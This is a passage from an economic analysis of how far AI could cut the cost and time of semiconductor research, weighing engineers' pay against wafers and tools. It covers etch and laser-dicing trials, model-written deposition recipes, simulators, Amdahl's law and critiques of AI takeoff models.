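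The saving in time is less certain. Each batch has to wait for the machine and then for measurement, which can take days when it involves an electron microscope. Twenty-six batches of one recipe could take longer than the engineer's 21 batches of four. An algorithm that proposes several recipes at once would reduce the waiting, but it would have to choose some of them before seeing the others' results.

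Kanarik and colleagues counted the cost of wafers, measurement and machine operation in finding a recipe, but not the engineers' time. The charge for the machine may include operators' wages. Engineers' pay could add substantially to the total. Gottscho puts a real trial at half a day, so 84 trials would take 42 working days. At the average labor cost of $335,000 a year and 250 working days a year, an engineer who did nothing else in that time would cost about $56,000. Pay would then be 35% of a total of $161,000.

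### What a simulated etch cannot show

Real wafers differ before they enter the machine, the machine drifts from week to week, and measurements contain errors. An engineer may have to repeat a trial to find out whether a difference is real. Kanarik and colleagues used a simulator partly to avoid this variation, which would have made the players hard to compare. Their simulated results still varied by about 2 nanometres, but only because the simulator used a coarse grid to save computing time.

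The game also ended when the hole had the right shape. A company would still need a full run to find out whether that shape works in a finished chip.

The comparison also depends on one expert's results in one game. The other engineers needed more trials, and Kanarik and colleagues found that the saving depended on which engineer they paired with which algorithm. They expect human knowledge to matter more in problems with more settings, where the best handover point would come later.

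### Later experiments

Four later experiments tested related methods, two of them on real equipment. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm to tune a laser that cuts finished wafers into chips. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write recipes for a machine that deposits thin films.

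The other two experiments used only simulations. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) is again about plasma etching. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a language model adjust the software recipes that engineers use to correct mask patterns.

| Experiment | Baseline | Trials or wafers used | Who measured it |
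|---|---|---|---|
| Leeftink and colleagues, real laser | Manual tuning: 2 to 4 weeks, 2 to 3 wafers | About 3 weeks, 4 wafers | A university and the laser's maker |
| Penkov and colleagues, real deposition machine | None; the planned human-written recipe was not run | 4 scored depositions | The research team |
| Gu and colleagues, simulated etch | 84 trials for an engineer, at least 20 for the 2023 combination | 5 trials | Universities, with a Lam co-author |
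| Li and colleagues, simulated lithography | Seven other automated methods | 10 simulations per case for every method | A university, a company and a research centre |

### The laser saved an expert's time

Leeftink and colleagues worked with the laser manufacturer ASMPT to set 11 parameters across the three passes its dicing laser makes over a wafer. Their algorithm ran 174 trials on four production wafers. A technician could operate the machine throughout, so the company needed much less of an expert's time.

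The algorithm did not need fewer wafers than the two to three usually allowed for manual tuning, although the experiment did not compare it directly with an engineer. It used three wafers even on bare silicon, which was an easier problem.

The algorithm's recipe cut 3.25 wafers an hour, compared with 3.01 for the engineer's, and produced chips of similar strength. An engineer might have needed more wafers to match that speed, so the algorithm may have got more out of each wafer. But the fastest acceptable recipe, at 4.03 wafers an hour, came from an engineer who refined the algorithm's result.

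That is the reverse of the order that worked best in the etching game. Penkov and colleagues describe a similar case from another group's experiment with sputtering, a way of depositing films. A person who followed rules learned from an algorithm's data made a less disordered film than the algorithm had. Engineers may therefore be useful at the end of a project as well as at the beginning.

Careful planning did save some chips. Technicians had to break 20 chips to test the strength of those made with a single recipe. The algorithm used only optical inspection for its first 117 trials and added strength tests for the last 57. Testing strength in every trial would have destroyed another 2,340 chips. The saving compared with engineers may be smaller, because they may also skip strength tests on recipes that visibly crack the wafer.

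### An error that only a real trial revealed

Penkov and colleagues made X-ray mirrors rather than chips, but the work resembles part of chipmaking. Each mirror had 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, and each pair had to be 6.85 nanometres thick. The team used the language models Claude Opus 5 and later Claude Fable 5.1 to write the machine's recipes.

Before the deposition runs, the researchers used the laboratory's past records to calculate how long the machine should deposit each material. They calculated that the layers would be within 0.5% of the thickness in an earlier mirror. When the machine ran with those records as its calibration, the thickness was off by 20%.

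The model then used the measured thickness to correct the recipe, which reduced the error to 2.26%, within the team's preset 3% limit. A further correction reduced it to 0.79%. The model fixed the problem in very few trials, but better analysis of the old records would probably not have revealed it, because the machine had presumably changed since the laboratory made them.

The experiment can't show how many trials the model saved. The researchers had planned to deposit a mirror from a recipe that a person wrote in the same software, but they never did. A person using the same records might well have made the same 20% error and corrected it just as quickly. The researchers also helped the model by changing its instructions seven times, and three of those changes added knowledge about the process that the records lacked.

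Even so, models like these may overcome the main weakness of the algorithms in the 2023 contest, which started with no information about etching. Language models are trained on text about plasma chemistry and can use a machine's manual. They might therefore take over the early stage, where the engineers did best, but testing this would require a fair comparison on real wafers.

### Moving trials into software

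Engineers can also save wafers by simulating a process before they run it, which the industry calls virtual fabrication. Gottscho compared the costs for the kind of etch used in the 2023 contest. He included an emulator, a neural network trained to imitate the simulator and give answers much faster.

| | Real machine | Simulator | Emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Over $1 million for the machine | $100,000 of programming time | $30,000 of simulations |
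| Cost of one trial | $1,000 | $0.11 | Far less than one cent |
| Time for one trial | Half a day | 8 minutes | About a thousandth of a second |

Programming the simulator costs as much as 100 real trials, and the best engineer needed only 84 to solve the whole problem. The simulator is worth building only if engineers can use it for several recipes, or if a real trial costs much more than $1,000. It also replaces spending on wafers with spending on programmers, which raises the labor share. If AI reduced the programming cost to $10,000, the simulator would have to save only about ten trials to pay for itself. Making simulators cheaper to program could save more wafers than choosing each experiment slightly better.

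A simulator still needs real measurements. Kanarik and colleagues calibrated theirs with existing experimental data until it reproduced the general behaviour of real etches. A company working on a new material would have to pay for much of that data.

Gu and colleagues' five trials show how a comparison can leave out these costs. Their method trains an emulator on existing data, then trains a second network on the emulator before testing it on a machine that was also simulated. The five trials exclude the data used to train the emulator. Those data cost almost nothing in simulation, but on real equipment they could take many wafers to collect. The figures for engineers and for the 2023 combination come from a different test, run on Kanarik and colleagues' simulator, so the reduction from 84 trials to five is not a measured saving.

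Other work on virtual fabrication is at an earlier stage. In slides for a February 2026 workshop, Jambunathan (2026) lists fewer trial-and-error experiments and fewer discarded wafers among the aims of a simulated etching process. A conference poster, *Towards a "virtual fabrication tool" for ultra-high precision semiconductor manufacturing*, describes using simulation to search for the pressure and temperature that etch a wafer most evenly. Neither is evidence that a fab has used fewer wafers.

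### Correcting masks before anyone makes them

Lithography blurs and distorts small shapes, so engineers alter the pattern on the mask to compensate. The software recipe for these corrections can contain thousands of lines of special rules, and a new rule may interfere with an old one. Li and colleagues gave a language model the recipe, the manuals and a commercial lithography simulator. After each simulation, the model recorded lessons for later attempts.

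One experiment compared methods on 20 small pieces of a chip layout by measuring how far the worst-placed edge was from its intended position. Each method got ten simulations per piece.

| Average worst error, nanometres | Transistor-gate layer | First metal layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 | 22.1 |
| Bayesian optimization | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Best of the other language-model methods | 16.5 | 17.8 |
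| Li and colleagues' method | 5.4 | 15.7 |

This is fairly strong evidence that better analysis can get more from the same number of trials, because every method had the same simulator and the same budget. Part of the gain came from the model's notes on earlier trials. When the researchers stopped the model from updating them, the average worst error on the gate layer rose to 8.1 nanometres. The method used more computing, with about six calls to the language model for each simulation.

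The test did not include human engineers, and nobody printed the corrected patterns on a wafer. If a simulator misses a printing problem, a company may discover it only after paying for the mask. The layouts came from an academic design kit for 45-nanometre chips, a much older generation than the ones that cost the most to develop.

### Fewer design hours or fewer failed chips

In chip design, AI could lower the labor share by saving engineering hours, or raise it by preventing mistakes that require new masks. The 3-nanometre chip in the earlier example cost $362.5 million, including one respin, and pay made up 61% of the total.

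| Change to the chip design example | Masks and wafers, $ million | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 61% |
| Half as much spending on pay | 82 | 44% |
| No respin | 41 | 68% |

A tool that writes scripts or test programs can save engineers hours without making the first chip more likely to work. They could spend that time on more thorough checks or on designing a more complicated chip. A supplier's figure for hours saved is therefore weak evidence that the tool saves masks or wafers, even if the figure is accurate.

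An independent test of whether AI agents reduce failed tape-outs would have to follow similar chips, some designed with agents and some without, until the fab returned them. That takes more than a year for a large chip, and each result requires a mask set. The test would also need many chips, because engineers have to redo some designs for reasons that design tools can't control, such as a change in what customers want. Li and colleagues' results apply to only one cause of failure, patterns that print badly, and don't show whether agents catch mistakes in a chip's logic.

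### Cheaper analysis can create more tests

The number of test wafers a company uses is the number of results it pursues multiplied by the wafers each result needs. If AI halves the wafers needed per result, the total stays the same when the company pursues twice as many results and rises by half when it pursues three times as many.

Lam itself expected engineers to try more ideas. In its announcement of the 2023 contest, reprinted by EMSNow as *Lam Research AI Study Identifies Game-Changing Development Approach* (2023), Kanarik suggested that engineers could "explore innovations that may have been out of reach" because of limited time or money.

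The laser experiment is a small example of cheap ideas giving researchers more to test. After the search, Leeftink and colleagues used the algorithm's final model to propose three more recipes at almost no cost, including one that favoured strength and one that favoured speed. They had to test each on a new wafer, and the fast recipe cracked the corners of 16% of the chips. The search had taken four wafers, and the final comparison, which included the engineers' recipes, took seven. A company that wanted only one working recipe would not have tested them all.

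In the short term, fabs limit how many experiments engineers can run. Engineers typically need approval for a set number of wafers and a set amount of time, according to JMP (2025), the abstract of a talk published by a statistical-software company. A speaker in another talk published by JMP says that a board's decisions add to the fab's own delays, which makes a long series of experiments hard to carry out. Under such limits, better analysis would first help engineers learn more from the wafers they are allotted. Demand for more tests would lengthen the queue, and the number of wafers would rise only if managers approved more or bought more machines.

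Past research spending gives some reason to expect that better analysis would lead to more testing. Simulation and statistical planning have improved for decades, yet Hutcheson estimates that the research cost of a new logic process has been rising by almost 30% per generation. This doesn't prove that better analysis caused more testing, because the processes also became harder to develop, but it does show that better tools have not been enough to reduce the total research cost.

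The evidence suggests that better analysis can reach a fixed research goal with fewer wafers, but the saving across a whole process is probably much less than half. The 2023 result applies to tuning a single step. If half the test wafers in the earlier process example are used for this kind of tuning, and AI halves that number, the company would use 15,000 fewer wafers a year, a quarter of the total. That would save about 13% of its research budget if it borrows a production line, but only about 4% if it runs its own pilot line.

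The total number of test wafers is less likely to fall. Chipmakers compete to introduce better processes sooner, so they have a strong reason to spend any savings on more experiments. The direct evidence for this is thin, but no experiment here shows a company using fewer wafers overall. It is therefore safer to assume that physical spending will stay the same or rise when estimating a company's future research budget.

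## What follows if only the engineers' work is automated

If AI did all the work of research staff at no cost, a US chip company with an average budget could do about 2.7 times as much research for the same money. A centre with imec's costs could do only about 1.6 times as much, because it spends a larger share of its budget on wafers, tools and services. Both figures hold only if each experiment needs the same physical inputs as before, at the same prices. They measure how much more research a budget would buy, and the gain in how soon results arrive could be very different.

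### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share. His argument applies to any job that has a part nobody can speed up.

Suppose a job takes 100 hours. Engineers spend 60 of them planning and analysing, and a machine runs for the other 40. If software does the engineers' part ten times faster, the job takes 46 hours:

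60/10 + 40 = 46

That is about 2.2 times as fast. If the engineering took no time, the job would still take 40 hours, so it can't go more than 2.5 times as fast.

In general, let s be the share of the time that gets faster, and k the number of times faster it gets. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − s) + s/k, which gives:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − s). Most of the gain comes while k is still small. In the example, making engineering 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster raises the speed-up only from 2.17 to 2.46.

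### From hours to dollars

The same formula works for a budget if the company uses its savings on pay to run more experiments. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on 100 experiments, and its costs are split as the US chip industry's were in 2022. Each experiment then costs $636,000 in pay and $364,000 in everything else. If AI does the staff's work for a tenth of the price, an experiment costs $427,600, and the same budget covers 234 experiments.

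| Illustration, $100 million budget | Experiments | Spent on pay or AI, $ million | Spent on everything else, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 100 | 63.6 | 36.4 |
| AI does it for a tenth of the price | 234 | 14.9 | 85.1 |
| AI does it for nothing | 275 | 0 | 100 |

If engineers' work makes up a share s of the cost of an experiment and becomes k times cheaper, the cost of one experiment falls from 1 to (1 − s) + s/k. The number of experiments therefore rises by the same ratio as before.

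The company in the table uses 2.3 times as many wafers, masks and machine hours as it did with human engineers. If it couldn't get the additional ones, it could still run the original 100 experiments and cut its budget by more than half, but it would learn no more than before.

### Limits for the measured shares

The shares in this table come from the official survey and from imec's and SMIC's accounts. The results use unrounded shares where possible.

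| Costs that AI takes over | Share of budget | Gain if the work is ten times cheaper | Gain if it is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip industry, all labor | 64% | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| The same, counting tool purchases instead of depreciation | 61% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| US chip-making machinery, all labor | 57% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| imec, all pay | 38% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| SMIC, all pay | 34% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| US chip industry, researchers only | 55% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
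| US chip industry, labor and all unclassified costs | 84% | 4.0 | 6.1 |

The limit is far more sensitive to the labor share when that share is high. Adjusting imec's accounts for agency staff and visiting engineers can raise its labor share from 38% to 48%, but that raises the limit only from 1.6 to 1.9. Raising the US share from 64% to 84% more than doubles the limit. Uncertainty about the accounts therefore hardly matters for process development, where the limit stays between 1.5 and 1.9 across the whole adjusted range for SMIC and imec. For the US industry as a whole, the limit depends heavily on what companies record under "other".

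The limit of 6.1 is too high, since "other" includes the electricity for research fabs. But 2.7 may be a little low, because a company without engineers would not pay for their travel, training or journal subscriptions, which the survey also counts under "other". That category is 18.5% of the budget. If a quarter of it disappeared, the remaining costs would fall from 36.4% to 31.8% of the budget, and the limit would rise to 3.1.

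In the row for researchers only, technicians and support staff are not automated, since many of them handle samples and machines. The limit of 2.2 is calculated as if they earned the same on average as researchers. They probably earn less, in which case researchers account for more of the payroll and the limit is somewhat higher.

An average of 2.7 may not describe any company well. If fabless firms have a labor share of 70% to 80%, as the survey arithmetic suggested, their limit is between 3.3 and 5. By the same arithmetic, the limit for the other companies is between 1.8 and 2.3.

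### When the formula is not a ceiling

The calculations so far use a fixed amount of wafers and tools per experiment, but in practice engineers can sometimes think harder and test less. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a company can substitute engineering for wafers and tools. If σ is 0.5, for example, a 10% fall in the price of engineering relative to wafers leads a company to use about 5% more engineering per wafer.

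Let research output, labor (L) and physical inputs (K) all equal 1 today. If the elasticity stays constant, then:

output = (s × L^ρ + (1 − s) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this formula for AI research, with computing power in place of wafers. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ falls towards zero as labor grows without limit. If physical inputs stay at 1, output approaches:

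(1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With fixed proportions, the elasticity σ is 0, so the exponent is 0 and the limit is 1. The company gains nothing, because its extra engineers have no wafers to work with. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the limit is 1/(1 − s). When σ is 1, the formula becomes L^s × K^(1 − s), which keeps growing as long as labor does.

A company that also spends its former payroll on wafers and tools can buy 1/(1 − s) times as many, which raises its output by the same factor beyond the limit above. The table shows both cases for the US labor share of 64%.

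| Elasticity of substitution | Limit if physical inputs stay constant | Limit if saved pay buys more of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 21 | 57 |
| 1 | None | None |

The 2.7 figure is therefore an upper limit on what a budget can buy only if engineering can't replace any wafers. The etching contest suggests that it can replace some, at least when engineers are tuning a single step. But 2.7 is too high if the company can't get more wafers and engineering is a poor substitute for them.

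The larger numbers also hold only if the supply of labor is unlimited. If labor increases tenfold with no extra wafers, and the elasticity is 1, research grows to 4.3 times its original amount at the US labor share and 2.4 times at imec's.

Using the cost share for s also requires assuming that the company already buys the cheapest mix of engineers and wafers for its needs. A company short of machine time today would gain less from free engineering than its labor share implies.

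### Cost shares are not time shares

Calculating how much sooner results could arrive requires setting s in Amdahl's formula to the share of the schedule that depends on people.

Two of the times in the table are published. Gottscho, the Lam executive, put a real etch trial at half a day, and Swinnen of Ansys said a new Apple chip takes 18 months, which is counted here as design time only. The other times, including 12 weeks for a full run, are assumptions.

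| Illustration | Engineering | Fabrication and measurement | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One etch trial | Half a day | Half a day | 2.0 |
| One full run of a new process | 2 weeks | 12 weeks | 1.2 |
| A chip design that works first time | 18 months | 3 months | 7.0 |
| A chip design with one respin | 20 months | 6 months | 4.3 |

Labor was 42% of the cost in the earlier process example and 61% in the chip design example, which would suggest that automating it could speed up the work by at most 1.7 and 2.6 times. In these schedules, automation speeds up a process experiment by less than its cost share suggests and a chip design by much more. A longer fabrication time would reduce both speedups, and NVIDIA's supply lead times of more than twelve months suggest that the wait can be several times the three months assumed here.

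A fab can process many batches at once, so more money can buy more experiments per year without making any of them faster. That helps when the experiments are independent, since engineers can test 20 gas mixtures together as easily as ten if they have the wafers. It helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last one. If each full run takes 12 weeks, plus two weeks of planning and analysis, ten runs in sequence take 140 weeks. Making the planning and analysis instant would bring that down to 120. If better analysis also made three of the ten runs unnecessary, the project would take 84 weeks. Skipping those runs would save 36 weeks, compared with 20 from making the engineering instant.

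Fixed submission deadlines can erase even that gain. If Europractice's two deadlines in 2026 for TSMC's 7-nanometre shared runs are six months apart, a university team whose AI finishes a design four months early may still submit it on the same day as it would have without AI.

A fab can shorten the wait for an urgent batch by moving it to the front of the queue at every machine, though that delays the batches behind it. Engineers can also use short loops when those are enough to answer the question.

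### The cost of running the AI

AI labor also has to be paid for out of the research budget. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how quickly AI could automate thinking work, estimates that running a program with the computing power of a human brain would cost about $10 an hour, assuming that matching a brain takes ten suitable chips and each rents for $1 an hour.

A research employee at a US chip company costs about $168 an hour, based on $335,000 a year and 2,000 hours. At Davidson's price, AI would be about 17 times cheaper, and the gain for the average US company would be 2.5 times instead of 2.7. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. If the AI needed ten times as many chips, it would cost $100 an hour, and the gain would shrink to 1.3 times.

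Davidson gives two reasons why the price could be higher. Strong demand for AI chips could push up rents, and the first AI system able to do a task may be expensive to run. An automated team might also run many more simulations than engineers do. Free engineering would cut the cost of the 3-nanometre chip in the earlier example from $362.5 million to $141.4 million, a 2.6-fold gain. If the AI used four times as much computing for simulation, the cost would be $220.6 million and the gain would be only 1.6-fold.

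### Limited tools and growing budgets

One company can usually buy more wafers and machines without moving their prices, but if every chip company spent its former payroll on them at once, prices would probably rise. A 50% rise in the price of everything except engineering would lower the US limit from 2.7 to 1.8, and imec's from 1.6 to 1.1. If suppliers couldn't deliver more machines, the extra money would only push up prices, and research would grow only as far as engineers could take it with their existing tools.

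EUV scanners show how slowly supply might respond. ASML sold 48 in 2025, and most went to factories that make chips for sale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes this kind of delay by adding costs for expanding computing power and other capital too quickly. Users can adjust those costs.

A company that owns a fab could instead take capacity from production. In the earlier process example, research used 5,000 of the fab's 50,000 wafers a month. With free engineering and fixed proportions, the same budget would cover about 8,600. If the fab was full, the company would have to give up about 3,600 wafers a month that it could have sold. At the reported price of $30,000 each, that is about $1.3 billion of sales a year, not far below the entire research budget of $1.59 billion. The company would probably expand its research much less than the formula allows.

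Physical inputs can also grow for reasons unrelated to automating research. If chip sales doubled and companies kept spending the same percentage of revenue on research, their research budgets would double too. If engineering were also free and prices stayed the same, the average US company could do 5.5 times as much research as today. A factor of two would come from the higher sales, which might be to customers buying chips to run AI.

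Rising research costs would offset this gain over time. If costs rise by almost 30% per process generation, as Hutcheson estimates, a 2.7-fold gain would cover the increase for just under four generations, and imec's figure of 1.6 would cover it for fewer than two. Free engineering is a one-time saving, so companies would then again have to raise their budgets or run fewer experiments in each successive generation.

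### How published models treat wafers and tools

Economists often measure research effort in a way that counts physical inputs as researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) divides total research spending by the wage of skilled workers to get an "effective" number of researchers. US chip companies spent $47.4 billion on research in 2021. Dividing that by $335,000 gives about 141,000 effective researchers, but the industry had only 93,000 research employees. The other 48,000 represent spending on wafers, tools, electricity and other non-pay costs.

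Using the effective number of researchers does little harm when measuring past trends. As long as labor's share of spending stays the same, the effective number is about 1.5 times the real one, so both grow at the same rate. But it causes problems in forecasts of automation, because multiplying 141,000 effective researchers by ten also multiplies the wafers and tools by ten.

Davidson's takeoff model, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, separates thinking from other work more carefully. He estimates how research spending improves AI hardware, then uses a formula from the same family as the one above to calculate the effect of AI taking over some of the tasks. In this formula, the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from automating the rest.

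However, he measures automation by weighting each thinking task by what people earn for doing it. "AI can automate 100% of tasks" in hardware research therefore covers at most the labor share of the cost, which is 64% in the US survey, and excludes the cost of wafers.

According to Davidson, an unlimited supply of thinking would raise the world's output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same. He gives the example of building houses, which takes materials that thought can't replace. This limit applies to the whole economy and can't serve as an estimate for chip research, where the labor share and the ease of substitution may both be different.

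In Davidson's median simulation, AI takes 4.3 years to go from being able to automate 20% of the tasks in software and hardware research to being able to automate all of them. This timing raises a separate problem for hardware, because only about 18 full, consecutive wafer runs of 12 weeks would fit into that period. Davidson says he leaves out various delays, and he allowed for longer periods when he adjusted the results to reach his own forecast.

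Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) address chips most directly, in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* They ask whether progress would accelerate if AI improved chips, which then ran more AI. Their answer depends on r, the number of times chip technology doubles each time the total research put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

They begin with an r of about 5 for all research inputs together. They then assume that people's thinking is 60% of the inputs, which brings r down to 3. They double it to 6 because better chips also let developers train more capable AI. They lower it again to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and a little further because some experts think the current kind of chip is near its physical limits. They conclude that this loop has roughly a 65% chance of producing accelerating progress, if regulation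 and other human obstacles don't slow it down.

The 60% labor share is close to the US industry average of 61% to 64%, although they give no source for it. It is too high for process development. With imec's 38%, r would start at 1.9 and reach about 2.5 after the same doubling and the same cut of a third. The labor share would have to be below 15% to bring r under 1 at that stage, so the exact share is unlikely to change their conclusion.

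Their conclusion depends much more on how they use the share. Multiplying r by 60% is correct if the elasticity of substitution is 1, because each doubling of labor then raises research by the same 52%, however scarce wafers become. At an elasticity of 0.5 with no extra wafers, the first doubling raises research by 43%, the second by 27% and the third by 16%. Research can never exceed 2.5 times its starting level, so more labor alone can't keep the loop accelerating for long.

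Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe chip technology as virtual, like software, because they define it as the thinking done at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. That description fits most of NVIDIA's design work but fits TSMC's process development poorly, because engineers there have to run wafers to find out whether a new process works. They discuss a separate loop in which robots build chip factories, and they think it has about an 80% chance of accelerating progress. Robots that could build and run a fab would also make more test wafers, but AI would then have automated much more than the engineers' work.

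*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of research in one model. Better technology in one field helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research in all of them. That higher output could fund more wafers and tools, much as growing chip sales do. In a simulation with fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere, growth becomes explosive within six years.

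With fixed proportions, 5% automation would by itself add only about 5% to the research a budget buys. Explosive growth at that level of automation must come mainly from software and from the effects that fields have on each other and on the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. That may be hard in a fab, where machines already do most of the processing and a wafer still takes weeks to make.

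### Why arguments about software research don't carry over unchanged

AI companies face a similar limit, because their researchers need computing power to test new ideas. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson first sets out the case that limited computing power would soon stop automated researchers from speeding up progress. With equal shares for labor and computing and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labor would only double the pace, as the formula above gives 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

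Davidson then argues that the limit in software is probably much higher, and some of his reasons have no counterpart in a fab. When researchers make an AI algorithm twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments on the same computers. A better etching recipe doesn't make the next test wafer cheaper in the same way. AI researchers can also try an idea on a small model and work out what it would do in a large one, and Davidson notes that a factory has no clear equivalent.

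Chip research has partial equivalents in short loops and simulated etches, though neither can replace every real test. Chip designers already do most of their testing in simulation, so their work may be closer to software research than to process development.

Davidson also argues that people reorganise their work when one input becomes plentiful, which makes it easier to do without the other. He thinks fast AI researchers could do this in days or weeks. A chip company reorganising around automated engineering might need different machines or a new pilot line. imec took 21 months from announcing its NanoIC pilot line to opening the first cleanroom extension.

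Even within software, the evidence is divided. Whitfill and Wu used data on four AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power. They got 2.58, which would mean that labor could easily replace computing power. When they counted only experiments close in size to the company's largest models, the estimate was about zero, which would mean that labor could hardly replace experiments at all. Such experiments get more expensive as the models grow. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training its models.

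The second measure seems closer to process development, where testing at the frontier also gets more expensive as the price of mask sets rises. But this analogy doesn't give an elasticity for chip research. Estimating one would require data on how companies changed their use of test wafers when engineers became cheaper or more expensive.

A reader's comment below Davidson's post raises a problem for both sides, because a formula with a low elasticity limits the benefit of extra computing power as well as extra labor. A single slow researcher who applied it years ago would have concluded that a million colleagues could make progress only a few times faster. The same caution applies to chip research, because its labor share describes companies that employ tens of thousands of well-paid engineers. The formula is least reliable for a company with unlimited engineering and today's fabs.
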